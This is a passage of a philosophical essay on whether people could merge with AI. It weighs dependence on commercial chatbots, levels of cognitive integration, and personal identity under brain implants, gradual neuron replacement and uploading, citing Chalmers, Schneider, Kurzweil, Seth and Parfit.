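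Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports that he also counts the formation of human societies as a major transition. The biologists who drew up the original list in 1995 did too, but *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that critics have since objected that people in societies never fused into a higher-level individual. If joining a society counts as merging, people may well be merging with AI. But unlike mitochondria, people can leave one society, join another and raise children there.

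### Who can do without whom

Someone who can't get through a day without a chatbot has not merged with it, because the chatbot doesn't depend on her. If she closed her account, it would work as before, and OpenAI would lose one of its 900 million users. AI companies do need customers as a group, but so do supermarkets, and people who buy all their food at one supermarket have not merged with it.

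Ownership matters too. Nobody else can rewrite Otto's notebook without breaking into his house, but people who build their habits around a company's AI model have little say in whether the company withdraws it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Some users had become attached to the older model and protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT the following February.

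Clark and Chalmers allow that another person can hold part of someone's mind, such as a waiter who remembers which dishes a regular customer likes. This depends on the customer trusting the waiter, who also works for the restaurant. If the manager tells him to sell more fish, he may falsely claim to remember that the customer loves it. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It says they do not affect the answers, but users have to trust that claim.

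A person could avoid much of this by running an open model on her own computer with her own records, where no company could change it. That would be the closest thing yet to Otto's notebook. It would probably also be weaker than the best commercial systems, so she would give up some of the intelligence she hoped to share.

### Swapping the partners

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, proposes five levels between using a tool and sharing a mind:

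| Level | What happens | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | A person uses AI for a task and could stop without changing her habits | Current tools |
| Scaffolding | AI organises information, but she sets the goals and judges the results | Common |
| Recurrent coupling | She and the AI develop lasting routines that depend on each other | Emerging |
| Partial integration | What they do next depends on a shared history, and each corrects some of the other's errors | Possible with agents |
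| Full cognitive integration | Both maintain and revise the same memories, and use them for many purposes | Not established |

Evidence of full integration would have to show that a person's recollections change the AI's record, and that the record changes what she later remembers or infers. The shared memories would also have to last and help with tasks unlike those in which they arose. Frequent use would not be enough, since a driver may be unable to find her way without a navigation system even though the two form no shared memories of the journey.

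A fair test of a merger would keep the connection in place and exchange the partners. Switching the AI off would be unfair, as would taking away Otto's notebook, which would show only that he has Alzheimer's. If a novelist had worked with the same AI for five years, researchers could have her plan one chapter with that AI, another with a fresh copy of the same model, and a third with a copy that has another novelist's history. If she did equally well with the fresh copy after a day's practice, she would be relying on a replaceable tool. The researchers would also give her AI to a different novelist, and if it worked just as well for him, it would not depend on her.

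A novelist and her editor of twenty years might pass both tests, so passing them would show a close partnership but not a merger. The merger thesis also requires a novelist who works with an AI to share in its growth. To test this, the researchers could upgrade the AI while keeping its memories, then ask her to choose between pairs of plot outlines whose faults earlier readers had agreed on. She would keep the AI's help but have to explain each choice in her own words and defend it against new objections. If the AI's choices improved with every upgrade but her explanations stayed the same, she would not be sharing in its growth.

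## Would the merged person still be the same person?

A novelist's judgment might improve with every upgrade of her AI, but she would benefit only if she were still the one judging. If merging ended her life and left someone else with her name and memories, it would be a slow way of replacing people with machines, which many advocates of merging hope to prevent.

"The same person" can mean someone exactly alike or the very same individual. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twins are exactly alike, but they are two people, and if Chalmers dies, his twin's survival doesn't save him. A woman of seventy differs in almost every quality from the girl she was at seven, yet she is the same individual. The merger thesis allows people to change as much as she did, or far more, but it requires that they still exist afterwards.

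### What makes someone the same person

On biological accounts, a person lasts as long as her living brain or body. Psychological accounts require a chain of memories, intentions and character in which each stage grows out of the one before. The pattern view, which Kurzweil favours, is a psychological account that treats the mind as a program. On this view, a person is the way her brain organises information, and she survives wherever that organisation continues.

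| Account | Brain implant | Replacing neurons one by one | Uploading from a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same brain or body | She survives while her brain lives | She probably dies at some point | She dies, and the upload is someone else |
| Psychological continuity | She survives if her memories and character carry on | She survives | She survives, on many versions |
| Continuing pattern | She survives if the pattern does | She survives | She survives, but so does every other copy |

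On all three accounts, a paralysed man who moves a cursor with an implant is still the same person. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) notes that the more radical enhancements would require uploading or gradually replacing the nervous system, and the accounts differ on whether someone would still be the same person after either of those.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34 percent favoured a psychological account of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. Another 12 percent thought that identity depended on some further fact, such as a soul. The survey also described a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. Thirty-eight percent said the traveller would survive, and 31 percent said the traveller would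 die.

### Schneider's warning and Kurzweil's reply

In August 2019 the philosopher Susan Schneider wrote in the *Financial Times* that Musk's plan could amount to "suicide for the human mind", Futurism reported. People might use chips to become more intelligent, but she warned that "there will be a point at which you end your life" (The Next Web, 2019).

Susan Schneider's book *Artificial You*, excerpted in Nautilus as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), describes two ways a person might not survive merging with AI. If chips cannot support consciousness, someone who replaced the parts of her brain responsible for it would go on talking and working but no longer experience anything. Even if chips can support it, enough changes might leave a different person. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines someone who adds a chip for memory, years later another for the internet,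 and then more and more. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. She does not say when the change would happen, and a person might not notice it.

However, large changes do not always seem to end a person. Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a 62-year-old Dutchman whose brain electrodes relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic. With the current off, he was clear-headed but bedridden. When his doctors asked him in that state what he wanted, he chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the current on. They let that decision stand when he was manic too, which makes sense only if he was the same man in both states.

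Schneider's newspaper article also used a story by Greg Egan, according to *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be Suicide*. In the story, people receive a chip called the jewel at birth. It learns to imitate the brain until the two produce the same thoughts, and doctors later remove the brain. Schneider doubts that the jewel could ever be the person, because it existed beside the person's brain for years, and throwing the brain away does not seem to turn the jewel into that person.

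Kurzweil replies that bodies replace their parts all the time. In a passage Schneider quotes, he writes that most cells turn over within weeks and that even neurons exchange all their molecules within a month. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years even though the water is always new.

Kurzweil exaggerates, since Kirsty Spalding and colleagues (2005) dated human neurons by the radioactive carbon in their DNA and found that those in the cortex were about as old as the people they came from. Still, people survive changes in much of their brain's matter, so survival cannot require all the same atoms. But biological accounts rarely require that. A tree remains the same tree as it exchanges matter with the soil and air, because the living tree carries out the exchange. Kurzweil's reply does not show that a pattern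 could survive without a living brain.

### When the original is still there

Schneider tests the pattern view with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain condition that could kill him at any moment, and a company offers to transfer his mind to an android. He lies down in the scanner expecting to get up healthy. The scan works, but he is still lying there and still ill. The android gets his possessions and legal identity, and the original Jake lives out his days in a colony on the Moon.

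If having Jake's pattern were enough to be Jake, the man and the android would both be Jake, and so would be the same person. But one can be asleep on the Moon while the other plays tennis on Earth, so they can't be the same person, and having the pattern is not enough.

Schneider considers also requiring a person to follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake walked out of the laboratory and flew to the Moon, while the android started somewhere else, so only the man is Jake. This solves the problem but rules out uploading from a scan.

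Another remedy is to say that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely, so the android would be Jake only if the original were gone. If a nurse stopped the original's heart just as the android woke, the android would be Jake, but if she hesitated, it would be a copy, although nothing about the android itself would be different. Chalmers presents this difficulty as an argument against destructive uploading, in which the scan destroys the brain. If the copy is not the original person while the original lives, it is hard to see how killing the original could make the copy that person.

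### One percent a month

Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite view, that the person would stay the same. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain every month with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After one month he is surely still Dave. If the patient is the same person each month as the month before, then the patient is still Dave after 100 months, when the whole brain is silicon.

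Small steps can add up. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Perhaps Dave likewise survives a little less each month. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, because the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be slowly killing everyone. A defender of the biological account could answer that food, unlike silicon, becomes living tissue.

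Chalmers then imagines speeding the process up. If Dave can survive it over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over several hours while awake, or over minutes. In the extreme case, a machine replaces the whole brain at once, which is hard to distinguish from destroying Dave and starting a copy. Chalmers admits he cannot settle the question. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before destructive uploading, and is reasonably confident only about gradual uploading.

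In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, the philosopher Clas Weber argues that people can consistently believe they would survive having their brain gradually replaced but not having it copied. He is responding to Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who think the speed of replacement makes no difference to survival. Replacing a brain at 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and they see no faster rate at which the patient would suddenly stop surviving.

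Weber thinks speed matters because it affects how much the old parts can influence the new ones. When one member of a string quartet leaves every few years, each newcomer learns the group's style from the other three. If all four left at once and four strangers learned the style from recordings, most listeners would call it a new quartet. In a slow replacement, Dave's remaining neurons help determine what each new circuit does, whereas in an instant one the machine sets up everything. This is a good reason to prefer slow methods, but influence comes in degrees, so a surgeon could not use it to decide how slow the replacement must be.

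### The fading-qualia argument

None of this helps Dave if a silicon brain has no experiences. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that it would have them. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. With Dave as the patient, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose silicon cannot support experience. A robot whose chips interacted exactly as Dave's neurons do would then feel nothing.
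2. Surgeons could turn Dave's brain into the robot's by replacing one neuron at a time. Each chip does what its neuron did, so his behaviour never changes.
3. Somewhere along the way his experience must disappear, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappears suddenly, one neuron makes the difference between vivid experience and none. Surgeons could turn his experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip, and no known law of nature contains such a jump.
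5. If it disappears gradually, a patient halfway through has faded experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red uniforms but sees a tepid pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache but feels a slight twinge.
6. Joe reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the supposition about silicon.

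John Searle, a philosopher who held that consciousness depends on the brain's biology, imagined something worse than Joe's condition. As chips replace her neurons, a patient loses her sight and wants to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers answers that nothing in her brain could produce this new state of horror, because her remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. This reply to Searle is convincing, but it does not rule out a patient who goes blind without noticing.

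People can miss large changes. Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin (1998) had a stranger ask pedestrians for directions, then swapped him for another man while two people carried a door between them. About half the pedestrians kept talking without noticing. Joe's mistake is much bigger, since he is wrong about all his senses at once even when he pays attention, but his brain has no way to detect it. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes this objection to a related argument, in which a switch between neurons and chips turns a patient's experience of red into blue and back. Schwitzgebel doesn't find it absurd that the patient would fail to notice if the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way.

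This is a serious weakness because the set-up guarantees that Joe will report vivid experiences whether or not he has them. His reports are therefore not evidence that he has them, and someone who distrusts the robot's claim to be conscious has little reason to trust Joe's.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes how experience could end without fading or suddenly vanishing. Suppose a woman replaces the wool in a jumper with nylon, one stitch at a time. The design never gets fainter and no single stitch stops the jumper being woollen, but halfway through there may be no definite answer about whether it is still woollen, and by the end it certainly isn't. If an experience is a pattern of activity in living brain tissue, there may similarly be no definite answer about whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, though he would not be having a dull one. The drawback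 is that there might be no fact about whether Joe's headache hurts, which many people will find as hard to believe as fading.

### Could a chip replace a neuron?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that only living things can be conscious and doubts that replacing neurons with chips could work at all. Some neurons appear to fire to protect themselves from the by-products of their metabolism, so an exact substitute would need a metabolism too. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, and chips would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he concludes that the argument "fails at its first hurdle".

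But Chalmers argues only that any exact functional duplicate of a conscious brain would be conscious, which could be true even if nobody can build one from silicon. Seth's examples matter more to someone deciding whether to have the operation, because an argument about exact duplicates doesn't show that an approximate one would be conscious. Approximate chips might still preserve consciousness, since coffee and fever change how neurons fire without making people unconscious, and a chip's errors might be no larger than that.

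Seth and Chalmers would still disagree about whether a perfect simulation of a brain would be conscious. Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer. He thinks consciousness is like computing because it depends on how the parts interact. Seth thinks it may be more like rain, which a simulation does not produce.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

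Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is psychological continuity, rather than whether someone remains the same person. He imagined surgeons putting the two halves of a woman's brain into different bodies, so that two people wake up with her memories and character. She cannot be both, because they are two people. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that she had lived, and it would be odd if the other half's survival meant that she had died. Parfit concluded that she is identical to neither person but still has what matters, because she is psychologically continuous with both.

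Chalmers considers this the optimist's best answer to the copy problem. Jake would survive, in the way that matters, as both the android and the man on the Moon. But the man on the Moon would still have the disease, and the two might disagree over who owns Jake's house. Parfit's view implies that having a healthy successor is about as good as recovering, and Jake could reasonably disagree.

The view is more helpful for gradual merging, because psychological connections can be strong or weak. Schneider's patient can ask how much of what she cares about would carry on, without anyone having to find the exact chip at which she stops being herself. A mathematician who wants to see a theorem proved may accept enormous changes, while a father may refuse any that could weaken his love for his daughter.

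### One part in a million

If intelligence is an amount of processing and Ruth's grows a millionfold, as Kurzweil forecasts, the cloud would do 999,999 units of work for every one her brain does. In one second, the whole system would do as much as her brain alone could do in eleven and a half days. If her brain stopped, the system would lose 0.0001 percent of its capacity.

Kurzweil thinks Ruth would have become far more capable. In his 2024 book, quoted by Nautilus, he writes that AIs will become part of us, so "it is we who will be doing those things". But the figures make the system look more like an AI with a small human part left in it.

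But even within the brain, a part's share of processing is a poor measure of its importance. The cerebellum has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, yet a few people are born without one and are plainly still people, though they may walk and speak unsteadily. Fewer than one neuron in a million makes orexin, a chemical that helps keep people awake, but these few cells can affect the whole brain. Thomas Thannickal and colleagues (2000) found that patients with narcolepsy, who fall asleep without warning, had lost 85 to 95 percent of their orexin neurons.

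It therefore matters what Ruth's brain does with its millionth of the processing. Suppose she wants to cure her brother's illness, the cloud designs the drug, and the whole system changes course when she changes her mind. She is then a person with an enormous amount of help. With the same division of processing, the cloud could instead choose the goals while her brain contributes only a fondness for swimming in the sea. The system would then be an AI with a remnant of a human in it.

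But control alone would not be a merger, since the owner of a large company also decides what thousands of people do. For Ruth herself to have grown, the cloud would have to carry her memories and concerns as well as her instructions. On a psychological account, most of Ruth could then be in the cloud, and she might outlive her brain. On a biological account, she would still be a woman attached to a large machine, and she would die when her brain did. Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis does not decide between these accounts, because Otto's notebook can hold some of his beliefs even if he could not survive in it.

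Kurzweil's comparison with a stream fits this case badly. If a stream carrying 200 litres a second grew a millionfold, it would carry about as much water as the Amazon. The old ripples might still be there beside one bank, but the overall pattern would be completely different. If Ruth survives only as long as her pattern stays the same, the growth that Kurzweil promises would end her. Otherwise, he needs to explain which changes she can survive.

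Chalmers suggests that a person survives even a complete overhaul of her mind if it happens one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the last. Childhood is an encouraging precedent, but the change would be much faster on Kurzweil's timetable. Ruth's intelligence would double about every nine months, so half of her mind would always be less than nine months old.

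### What experiments could settle

Neuroscientists can study how closely a device imitates a neuron. Attila Szűcs and colleagues (2000) connected an electronic neuron to cells from the circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach, and it restored their normal rhythm. That circuit has only about a dozen neurons, but researchers could try larger circuits and check for the differences Seth expects. He also suggests measuring whether large-scale brain activity can be predicted without the finer details. If adding data on a neuron's chemistry to a record of its firing never improved the predictions, silicon replacement would look more feasible.

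Experiments could also show how much an enhancement changes someone. Researchers could follow people with memory implants for ten years, test their memories, values and decisions with the device on and off, and compare them with similar people who had no implant. The results might show that one kind of implant changes people no more than ten years of ordinary life does, but they would not show how much someone can change and still be the same person.

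Schneider proposes studying consciousness in patients who have had parts of their brains replaced with chips. If they reported losing part of their experience, and surgeons could not restore it with better chips, the biological view would gain support. A test using chips that exactly duplicated the function of the original tissue would be uninformative, because patients would say the same things whether or not their experience had faded. Chalmers accepts that such a test would prove nothing, but he expects it to convince most people.

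No experiment could show whether an upload is the original person or a copy, because every account of identity predicts the same observations. Even a volunteer for a destructive upload could not settle the question. Whether or not the volunteer had survived, someone would wake up, remember lying down in the scanner and say the procedure had worked, and a volunteer who had died could not contradict them.
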